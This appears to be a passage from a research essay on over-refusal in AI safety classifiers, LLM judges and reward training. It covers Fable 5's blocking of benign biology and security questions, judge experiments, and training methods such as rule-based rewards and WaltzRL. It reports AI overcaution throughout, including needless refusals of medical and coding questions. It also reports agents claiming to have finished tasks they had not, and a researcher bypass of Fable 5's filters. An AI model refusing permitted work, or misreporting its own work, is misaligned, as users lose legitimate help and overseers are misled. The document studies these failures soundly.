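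Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model the day after launch, though the question soon got a normal answer. SC Media quoted an IBM security researcher who said that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it was remotely related to cybersecurity. Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filter.

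These cases are different kinds of mistake. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic counts secure coding and debugging as benign, so blocking a request for secure code was a wrongful denial under the company's own policy. But at launch, Anthropic's policy was to send most biology questions to Opus 4.8. A classifier that flagged "What is protein?" was arguably applying that policy correctly, and the policy was too broad. Anthropic also knowingly restricted some routine professional security testing. Retraining a classifier to follow its policy more accurately would fix the first kind of error but not the other two.

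Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the effect on medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 20.0% of PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. It refused 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases from symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of any set.

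The refused questions weren't especially hard. Fable 5 failed to answer 258 MedQA questions correctly, mostly because it refused, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Basic science questions made up 92% of its MedQA refusals but only 45% of the questions it answered. Many of the RareBench cases it refused involved inherited metabolic disorders in children, while the cases it answered included adult autoimmune diseases. The researchers could not establish why the refusals followed these patterns.

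They also found no sign of the promised fallback to Opus 4.8. Through Anthropic's developer interface, all 1,945 refused items came back under Fable 5's name, many with no text. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the MedQA questions correctly, so a user who was wrongly refused but got its answer instead would usually lose little, whereas a developer whose program got an empty reply would have no answer.

Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about developing leading language models without telling users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologized and made the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026), but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison quoted a company message promising that developers would also receive a reason for each refusal. Hiding the restriction would have made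 feedback more one-sided, because users can't complain about a denial they don't notice.

The filters then became stricter in one area and looser in others. On June 12, the US government restricted access to both models after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to look for and find software vulnerabilities, which its filters should have prevented. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

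Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

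### Grave risks or fear of blame

Anthropic defends the strict launch by saying that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person is often difficult to tell from a medical researcher. This is the familiar argument that a very high harm ratio justifies a very low threshold.

The argument doesn't justify every block. Opus 4.8 would explain what protein is, and so would an encyclopedia, so withholding Fable 5's answer prevented no harm, and no harm ratio can justify that block on its own. But Anthropic didn't have a filter that could reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones, and it says waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. If the alternatives were a long delay or a release without protection, a crude filter with a decent fallback could easily have been the best choice.

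The new classifier in June is harder to explain by harm alone. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and described what the technique had unlocked as routine defensive work, but still accepted more false positives on ordinary coding to block the technique. The company had just lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks, and another reported bypass could plausibly have led to another suspension, however little an attacker could have gained. If so, the blame ratio was higher than the harm ratio, although the penalty came from a government and not from a training reward. A defender of the decision could reply that keeping the model suspended would have harmed users far more than some extra false flags.

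Customers added pressure to loosen the restrictions. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A strict launch followed by gradual loosening is consistent with both fear of blame and concern about grave harm, and the two can operate together.

Better evidence would come from bypasses whose severity doesn't match their publicity. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If the company published these scores with every change to its filters, outsiders could compare the scores with the changes. A company acting from reasoned caution would respond strongly to a severe bypass that nobody outside has heard of and weakly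 to a harmless one in the headlines, while a company trying to avoid blame would do the reverse.

Anthropic says it verified that the August biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gave no miss rate. If the miss rate stayed level while fallbacks fell by 85%, the classifier had become better at telling which requests to flag, and the earlier false positives had added little protection. If it rose, the company had accepted more risk, perhaps because users complained.

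### Weighing defense against offense

A company could also write down in advance what a refusal costs. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way to do this, developed mainly at the security company Irregular. Experts rate each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
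- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer requires
- how much it would improve someone's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The framework covers both sides of the threshold formula. The likely harm from answering depends on how much the answer advances an attack, how bad the attack would be and whether the attacker could have managed without help. The harm from refusing depends on how much the answer would benefit defenders and how many of them ask. The scales have only four or five levels each and no common unit, so Linder and colleagues combine them in decision trees instead of calculating an expected loss.

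The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Applied literally, it would block requests to convert image files, which experts rated as having negligible defensive benefit. The policy therefore needs an earlier filter to identify cybersecurity requests. The more permissive sample policies use all five scales, and each organization can choose a policy that suits its tolerance for risk.

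The ratings ignore what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that differed only in its introduction and asked for the same actions. A model that ignored stated intentions would treat both requests alike. It also wouldn't penalize students for mentioning that they are authorized, which models in the cyber defense competition seemed to do. But a stated malicious purpose is useful evidence, and so is proof that a defender is authorized. Linder and colleagues suggest being more permissive with verified users, which would take some of this evidence into account.

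The experts sometimes disagreed about the ratings, particularly about how often legitimate users make a given request, which each expert judged from personal experience. The framework also rates one request at a time, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. Because the experts rated the requests by hand, nobody yet knows what false-positive rate a classifier trained on their ratings would have.

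## Controlled experiments on models acting as judges

Experiments on model judges can isolate the effect of a single change, because researchers give a judge the same cases twice and change only the stated consequences of errors, the examples or the wording. Published error rates for safety filters don't allow this when a company changes the policy, the training data and the cutoff together, as often happens. Most of the judges in these experiments grade work that another model has already finished, such as a software patch, and don't decide whether a rule allows an action.

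### Reviewers told what each error costs

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four models to review software patches. They took 360 reported problems in Python projects and chose two patches for each, one that had passed an automated test suite and one that had failed it. The models saw the problem, the patch, the surrounding code and a card with a second model's warning or all-clear, but couldn't run anything. Each model then gave the probability that the patch would fail, and a verdict.

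In the main test, each reviewer judged 400 patches under two prompts. One prompt weighted the two errors equally, and the other weighted accepting a failing patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one. Each prompt also included the cutoff from the threshold formula, which was a 50% chance of failure at equal weights and 9.1% at ten to one. Since the evidence was the same under both prompts, only the verdicts should have changed, not the probabilities of failure.

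At ten to one, a reviewer loses 10 points for accepting a failing patch and 1 point for rejecting a good one, so a program that rejected everything would lose exactly 1 point per pair of patches. Rejecting good patches can't account for more than that 1 point, so any further loss must come from accepting failing ones. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, on this basis, of how many failing patches each reviewer accepted. The changes in estimated risk come from a smaller test with 160 matched comparisons per reviewer.

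| Reviewer | Average change in estimated risk at ten to one | Points lost per pair | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −6.8 points | 2.55 | 16–26% |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.1 points | 1.37 | 4–14% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −7.9 points | 2.48 | 15–25% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | −9.6 points | 3.74 | 27–37% |

All four reviewers did worse than the program that rejects everything because they accepted too many patches. Telling them that wrongful approvals carried a high penalty did not make them over-restrictive. The losses don't show whether they rejected more patches than they did when both kinds of error were penalized equally.

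When the stated costs changed, probability estimates for the same patch moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, some up and some down. The costs explain only part of this movement, because models also give different estimates when they receive an identical prompt twice. In a check with 40 comparisons per reviewer, changing the costs moved the estimates of Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 by 4 to 7 points more than repeating the prompt did. For DeepSeek the difference was 2 points, which could be chance.

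On average, three of the four reviewers lowered their estimates of the chance of failure when errors were weighted ten to one, and Grok's barely changed. The estimates should have risen if the heavier weighting had made the models find more problems in the same patch. GPT-5.5 put only 1.5% of patches below a 9.1% chance of failure when errors were weighted equally, but at ten to one it put more than a quarter of the failing patches below that threshold. Its verdicts at ten to one matched its own estimates 97% of the time. It may have decided to accept a patch first and then given an estimate to match.

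Kudum and colleagues can't distinguish that explanation from simpler ones, such as anchoring on the number printed in the prompt. When the second model had cleared a patch, Mistral gave the exact cutoff as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, but never when the prompt omitted that number. It rejected all 37 patches, as the instructions required for ties. Because the costs and the printed cutoff always changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

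### Estimating risk separately from deciding

Kudum and colleagues also tested a system in which the reviewer estimates the chance of failure from a prompt that doesn't mention costs, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives its own failure score. Ordinary code then combines the two numbers, using a formula fitted on other patches, and applies the cutoff. When an operator changes the costs, only the cutoff changes, so the estimates keep the same meaning.

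When the two kinds of error carried equal penalties, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 points per pair, which is better than rejecting everything. At a ratio of ten to one, it accepted none. A blog post about the study, also titled *When Policies Change Probabilities*, reports that every variant ended up rejecting everything at that ratio. This is true of the variants with the cutoff in code, but the models' own verdicts still accepted many failing patches.

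Rejecting every patch was the best available policy under the test's conditions, although it sounds like over-restriction. Half of the patches were bad, and the estimates weren't accurate enough to identify any with less than a 9.1% chance of failing. Even GPT-5.5, the best reviewer at ranking patches, placed the good patch above the bad one in only about 74% of pairs.

The same policy could be far too strict in a real project. If only 5% of patches failed, accepting all of them would lose an average of 0.5 points per patch, while rejecting all of them would lose 0.95. The developers would have to refit the formula to the lower failure rate before using it.

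Code also used outside evidence more accurately than the reviewers did. Reviewers received a warning or an all-clear with a stated reliability, such as 80%, and revised their estimates. Estimates calculated in code from the same numbers were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

An interpreter could likewise estimate the chance that the invoice email breaks the rule and let code apply the cutoff. The company could then raise the cutoff before a tax deadline without changing the model. These estimates would be harder to check than those for patches, because a test suite can show whether a patch works but not whether an agent had "good reason" to share a customer's name.

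### Strict, lenient and merely reworded policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a task much closer to an interpreter's. Each judge read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then labeled the record safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the records fixed and changed the policy. A strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while a lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

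| Judge | Verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one. A few words in the policy can therefore make a judge much stricter without retraining, so a developer who feared blame could easily produce a strict interpreter.

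The interpreter's verdicts could still be right, because the experiment changed the rule itself, not the penalty for misapplying it, and a rule against "any violation" forbids more. Human labels help show whether the judges reacted too strongly. People had already labeled each record under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that the two labels differed for half of the records. If the 200 records in this test kept that split, people would have changed about half of their verdicts, which would mean that three judges overreacted and two underreacted. The comparison is rough, because the people didn't work from exactly the same two policies.

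Some judges also changed their verdicts when a policy was rewritten without changing its meaning. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy from the individual rules to a section at the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. The move changed 6.4% of Haiku's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini's and 9.1% of DeepSeek's, beyond the changes that occur when a judge runs twice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the study, showed no such effect across the rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning.

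In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the record unsafe every time it applied the original policy, but called it safe when the policy listed its exceptions first, even though none of them was relevant to the case. An operator comparing two versions of an interpreter could mistake such a change for drift.

Adding irrelevant version numbers and review committee notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that such details make a policy seem stricter. But describing safe behavior before unsafe behavior moved three of the judges toward safe verdicts. Neither result measures how strict a judge is independently of the policy's wording.

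### Examples that lean toward approval

Developers often put a few worked examples in a judge's prompt. If most are violations, as they might be when developers take them from an incident log, the judge could learn to expect violations. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this on a judge that decides whether an answer to a question about a video matches a reference answer.

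The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and its prompt contained four examples with verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues had it judge the same answers each time and varied how many of the examples were acceptances. They compared the results with human verdicts on 200 answers from each of two collections. Claude Opus 4.7 settled disagreements between the annotators. The table gives the results for one collection, NExT-QA, where 56.5% of the human verdicts were acceptances.

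| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58% | 27% | 38% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set A) | 55.5% | 37% | 46% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set B) | 55% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86% | 6% | 76% |

When most of its examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and about 20 points above it on MSVD-QA. When most were rejected answers, its acceptance rate stayed within 2 points of the human rate on both collections. On NExT-QA, it even rejected fewer good answers than it did with balanced examples.

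Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so accepted examples reinforced that lean while rejected ones had to overcome it. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. They also didn't record how close the judge was to giving the opposite verdict, which would have tested the explanation directly.

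The experiment used only one set of examples for each skew. The set with mostly accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, although that seems unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. The test went no further than three rejections out of four, so a prompt with only violations might still make a judge stricter. But the result is evidence against assuming that an incident log full of violations will make one stricter.

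An interpreter's own past decisions can also act as examples. Tian, Wang and colleagues found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) that earlier correct approvals can make a guard too permissive.

### Judges of finished work

Some judges are lenient without any skewed examples. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on judging whether agents had completed their tasks, using 1,019 records of agents operating web browsers, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled every record, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records.

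The judges mistook failures for successes much more often than the reverse. They were most likely to make this mistake when an agent said it had finished a task that it hadn't. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. On 284 especially hard records, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, which is little better than guessing.

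An interpreter that reads the agent's explanation of why an action is allowed could be misled in the same way. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from auto mode's input for this reason. The leniency in OSReward may therefore depend partly on what the judge reads, and an interpreter that sees only the user's request and the proposed action might not be lenient.

Other judges reject too much. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models from seven companies judge 3,241 solutions to programming problems without running the code. About 80% of the solutions were correct. None of the judges faced any penalty, but their decisions differed widely. Each judge's accuracy and rejection rate imply that GLM-5-Turbo rejected about 2% of the correct solutions and accepted 56% of the wrong ones, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected 46% of the correct ones and accepted 22% of the wrong ones. Doubao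 would be the better reviewer only if accepting a wrong solution did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Shu also took a majority vote of the seven judges. The panel rejected 33.7% of correct solutions when the vote was four to three, compared with 7.5% in other votes. If a close vote indicates a doubtful case, this looks like the tendency toward denial that one might expect under an open-textured rule.

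However, the panel was even worse at catching bad code. It accepted 53.6% of wrong solutions in close votes and 39.1% in the rest. In close votes, it made more wrongful rejections (about 140) than wrongful acceptances (about 60), mainly because most of the solutions were correct. In the other votes, it wrongly accepted about 206 solutions and wrongly rejected about 164.

Shu's explanation is that the stricter judges on the panel also tended to be worse at telling correct code from incorrect code, so their shared habit of rejecting could decide a close vote. Shu doesn't claim to have proved this with only seven judges. Still, the explanation suggests that an operator who uses several interpreters should check how often each one blocks legitimate actions before counting their votes.

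### Inaction and the answer "no"

A model may also favor denial because denying means that nothing happens. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. In some of the dilemmas, breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result. People often prefer harm through inaction to harm through action, which psychologists call "omission bias". The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did and usually recommended doing nothing.

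A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike the people, leaned toward answering "no" whatever the question. A preprint of the research names GPT-4o as an exception. Both biases also appeared in a third study, with 491 people and dilemmas from everyday life. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they were still strong in the models, while the human participants showed neither.

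The two biases could affect an interpreter differently. A bias toward answering "no" favors denial if the developer asks, "Should the agent send this invoice?", but approval if the developer asks, "Should the agent be stopped from sending this invoice?" Omission bias could also favor either decision. Denial looks like inaction because it leaves the invoice unsent, but in a system where actions go ahead unless the interpreter intervenes, denial requires the interpreter to act.

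Developers can measure a model's bias toward answering "no" by asking whether an action is allowed and, separately, whether it is forbidden. An unbiased model should give opposite answers. If the model says "no" to both, its answer depends on how the question is worded, and the system could send that action to a person for review.

Such checks matter because small changes in presentation can alter models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*) re-examined earlier studies and found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral views didn't hold up. A developer who tests an interpreter with a single prompt could be misled in the same way.

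### Why a general bias toward forbidding can't be assumed

Only the experiments by Weng and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues had models apply restrictions to agents' actions. The patch reviewers, the panel of code judges and the judges of video answers assessed correctness, and the judges in OSReward assessed whether an agent had done its job. The moral dilemmas involved moral rules, but the models only gave advice and could not block actions.

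Unlike a model that judges code, a model that interprets rules must also decide what an open-textured rule means, which no test suite can settle. A model's record of judging code is therefore weak evidence of whether it would read such a rule strictly or leniently.

The experiments also show no consistent direction of bias that developers could assume will hold in their own systems. GLM-5-Turbo and Doubao-Seed-1.6 made opposite kinds of error on the same code. Weng and colleagues shifted the same judges toward "unsafe" by using a committee's notes and toward "safe" by changing the order of topics. The reviewers told to be wary of bad patches accepted too many of them.

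The model reviewers in Kudum's experiment read that accepting a bad patch carried a ten-point penalty, but nothing happened to them when they accepted one. Training with unequal penalties would change the model itself, and could shift its judgments in a direction that describing the penalties in a prompt doesn't.

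## Training experiments that penalize wrongful denials

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each case several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who train an interpreter this way have to score each of its four possible outcomes, and the scores affect how cautious it becomes.

### Three reward tables

The three sets of scores below differ only for legitimate actions. As before, p is the probability that the action breaks the rule.

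| Scores for legitimate actions | Right approval | Right denial | Wrongful approval | Wrongful denial | Approve when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 0 | +1 | −10 | 0 | 0 (never approve) |
| A point for approving | +1 | +1 | −10 | 0 | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| A point for approving, a penalty for denying | +1 | +1 | −10 | −5 | 6/17 (35.3%) |

If a legitimate action scores zero whether it is approved or denied, approving averages −10p and denying averages p, where p is the probability that the action is not legitimate. Denying therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even for an email that is almost certainly harmless.

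If each correct approval earns a point, approving scores (1 − p) − 10p on average, or 1 − 11p, while denying still scores p. Approving is therefore better when 1 − 11p > p, which means p < 1/12.

The five-point penalty changes only the value of denying, which becomes p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5. Approving is better when 1 − 11p > 6p − 5, or when p < 6/17.

The threshold depends on the gap in score between the right and the wrong verdict. For a forbidden action, the gap is 11 points in every row. For a legitimate action, it is 0, 1 or 6 points, so the blame ratio is infinite, 11 or about 1.8. A bonus for right approvals therefore works like a penalty for wrongful denials. For example, scoring right approvals +6, right denials +1, wrongful approvals −10 and wrongful denials 0 would also give a threshold of 6/17.

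The five-point penalty is too high for the invoice emails. On the day before the tax deadline, when the harm ratio is 10, the right penalty for a wrongful denial is 0.1 points. With a five-point penalty, the interpreter would approve an email with a 20% chance of being a leak, even though the expected cost is $1,000 for approving it and $400 for denying it.

### The mix of training cases

Elkan's correction for a changed mix of cases also applies here. If half of the training cases but only 2% of actions in real use are violations, a 35.3% chance of a violation in training corresponds to a 1.1% chance in use. Without the correction, an interpreter trained with the five-point penalty would be very strict despite its lenient-looking reward table, denying any action with more than a 1.1% chance of being a violation.

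The share of violations among the training cases also matters early in training, before the interpreter can tell cases apart. Suppose it has to give every case the same verdict, and that right verdicts earn 1 point, wrongful denials score 0, and wrongful approvals lose 10. If half the cases are violations, denying everything averages 0.5 points and approving everything averages −4.5. If 2% are violations, denying everything averages 0.02 and approving everything averages 0.78. The same scoring would initially push the interpreter toward denial with the first mix and toward approval with the second.

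### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in an OpenAI chat model. Annotators ranked several replies to each safety-related prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to help train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. The chat model trained on those scores refused every request in the test set that it should have answered.

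Safety rankings made up just 1% of the reward model's data, and only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal that annotators had ranked as bad. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues attribute this failure to the imbalance in the data, not to annotators' fear of blame. To fix it, they replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal, so that the reward model would learn to score such refusals low.

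They then tested a more direct method. A language model answers simple questions about each reply, such as whether it refuses or criticizes the user, and a formula turns the answers into a score. They fitted the formula so that helpful replies to safe requests score higher than refusals, and added this score to the one from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The table gives the results of a human evaluation of about 350 prompts.

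| Training | Safe requests refused | Replies with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Corrected human rankings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards gave about 35 fewer needless refusals than the stricter model trained on corrected human rankings, but about 10 more unsafe replies. On this mix of prompts, the stricter model is better if an unsafe reply does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the rule-based model gave unsafe replies 4.0% of the time and the stricter model 0.2%.

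Other variants support the theory more directly. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer during training reduced one type of error but increased the other. Smaller grading models led to more needless refusals, so part of a model's caution can come from a grader that isn't good enough to recognize a harmless request.

The human evaluators were researchers on the team, though they didn't know which model had written each reply. The experiment also changed several things at once, including who produced the training examples, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalty on refusals.

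### Rewarding help within safety limits

A chat model can also give part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. One model scores a reply's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. A reply with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply gets almost none.

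Suppose a full answer earns 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is a severe violation, a general answer always earns 0.6, and a blunt refusal always earns 0.1. The model should answer in full when the chance of a violation is below 40% and otherwise give the general answer. If its only alternative were a blunt refusal, it should answer in full up to a 90% chance of a violation. Having the general answer available therefore makes the model more careful as well as more helpful.

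Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new reward made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and ambiguous requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, where the model trained with the new reward offered warnings or alternatives.

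Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

These scores don't show how often either model wrongly refused. A blunt refusal gets the lowest helpfulness grade, so fewer refusals would raise the average, but so would better answers. OpenAI also narrowed its policy on illicit behavior from refusing anything too close to advice on wrongdoing to forbidding only replies that would make harm materially easier. Some of the gain may come from this more permissive rule.

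A developer can also improve refusals without making them rarer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's boundary between answering and refusing but steers its refusals toward explanations and constructive suggestions. A model that interprets rules would then write more useful denial notices but still deny permitted requests at the same rate.

### WaltzRL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two models together in a system called WaltzRL. A conversation model drafts a reply, and a feedback model labels it unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or satisfactory. If there is a problem, the feedback model writes advice and the conversation model revises the reply. Both models started as Llama 3.1 8B.

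The conversation model earned one point for a reply that was both safe and not a needless refusal, and zero otherwise, so an unsafe reply and a needless refusal scored the same. The feedback model earned a point when its advice turned a bad reply into a good one and lost a point when it did the reverse, provided its label was correct. It also earned points for correct labels and proper formatting, although the researchers dropped the label reward in the second stage of training.

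| System | Attacks that got unsafe replies | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training the conversation model alone, with equal penalties for unsafe replies and needless refusals, cut both error rates by more than half. Penalizing needless refusals therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, at least when the model starts out making both errors often. Adding Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier that turned flagged replies into refusals, reduced successful attacks but increased needless refusals.

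The improvement may be partly specific to the test. The training prompts included harmless ones from OR-Bench, and WaltzRL cut needless refusals on that benchmark's hard set from 45.3% to 9.9%. On harmless prompts from FORTRESS, which wasn't used for training, refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. FORTRESS left less room for improvement, but the contrast is also consistent with the models having learned OR-Bench's style. Similarly, an interpreter trained on one company's invoices could do much better on held-out invoices and still block too many calendar invitations.

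Keyword-based rewards are particularly easy to exploit. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compares two ways of scoring whether a guard's explanation matches its label. The keyword-matching score rose almost to its maximum within a few training steps, although the explanations had not become that much more consistent with their labels. A language model judge scored more strictly.

### Penalties in the training of guards

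Experiments that explicitly penalize a guard's false positives seem to be rare. More of the published studies train the acting agent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, rewards agents for safe tool use and well-judged refusals over a whole task. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* learns from ten rounds of labeled examples, without separate penalties for false positives and false negatives.

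In *MedGuardBench*, one of the closest examples, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models to decide whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Each model learned first from worked examples, then through reinforcement learning that penalized false alarms and penalized missed dangers more heavily. The test used 729 cases involving drugs absent from training.

The same reward made some models stricter and others more lenient. False positives rose in seven of the 12 models and fell in five.

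| Model | Safe prescriptions flagged, before → after | Unsafe prescriptions missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6% → 12.9% | 1.6% → 4.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 26.0% → 16.3% | 2.1% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 16.9% → 28.3% | 3.7% → 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 15.4% → 40.1% | 4.7% → 1.6% |

On this roughly balanced test, ShieldGemma's extra false alarms would be worthwhile if missing a danger were at least eight times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of prescriptions were unsafe, missing a danger would have to be about 390 times as bad.

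Khosravi and colleagues used the same penalties for every model, so the experiment doesn't show what a heavier penalty for false alarms would have done. It does show that researchers can't predict an interpreter's behavior from the reward table alone and need to test the trained model.

Better reasoning and information did more to reduce false positives. When the researchers instead trained the models to write their own check of each risk before deciding, false positives fell in nine of the 12. Putting a ready-made check in the prompt didn't have this effect. Models trained without patient profiles had to flag many more safe prescriptions to catch a similar share of dangers.

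A common training method can also cancel the effect of a penalty's size. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model gives several answers to one case, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then usually divides by the spread of the scores. On a legitimate email, every verdict is either a correct approval or a wrongful denial. If the score depends only on the verdict, the standardized scores are the same whether the penalty for a wrongful denial is 0 points or 5. Two of the reward tables above, with thresholds of 1/12 and 6/17, would therefore train the same interpreter.

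*StepGuard* avoids this by applying its weights after standardizing the scores. Its guard had become too strict after training on labeled examples, so the researchers tried several remedies. The table gives each version's error rates and the harm they would cause in 1,000 actions if 2% were violations and each wrongful approval cost $5,000.

| Training | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions approved | Harm if a block costs $500 | Harm if a block costs $50 |
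|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples only | 30.7% | 8.9% | $159,000 | $24,000 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 24.7% | 11.7% | $133,000 | $24,000 |
| GRPO, triple weight on safe actions | 14.6% | 22.5% | $94,000 | $30,000 |
| More safe examples (70% of the data) | 15.5% | 23.8% | $100,000 | $31,000 |
| Balance-GRPO | 21.6% | 13.6% | $119,000 | $24,000 |

Giving safe actions three times as much weight as unsafe ones in training cut wrongful denials by about 10 percentage points but nearly doubled wrongful approvals. This is fairly direct evidence that this weighting can shift an action reviewer's errors as theory predicts.

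*StepGuard* proposes Balance-GRPO, which continually shifts weight toward whichever kind of action the guard currently judges less accurately. In two tests with working agents, it raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7% and from 60.0% to 66.7%, compared with ordinary GRPO. The rate of successful attacks rose by 0.3 percentage points in each test. But equal accuracy is the right goal only for some combinations of harms and violation rates. If a block costs $500, the version with triple weight on safe actions comes out best in the table, even though it approves the second-most violations.

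Equal penalties don't guarantee equal error rates. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains a guard called TS-Guard with a reward that deducts the same amount for labeling a safe action unsafe as for the reverse. In *StepGuard*'s tests, TS-Guard blocked 5.6% of safe actions but approved 25.3% of unsafe ones.

### Who decides that a denial was wrongful

A developer first has to treat needless denials as failures. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have, asks for Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". A model that refused everything would not meet that description. But that phrase doesn't specify how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, and a developer has to put a number on that tradeoff when designing a training reward.

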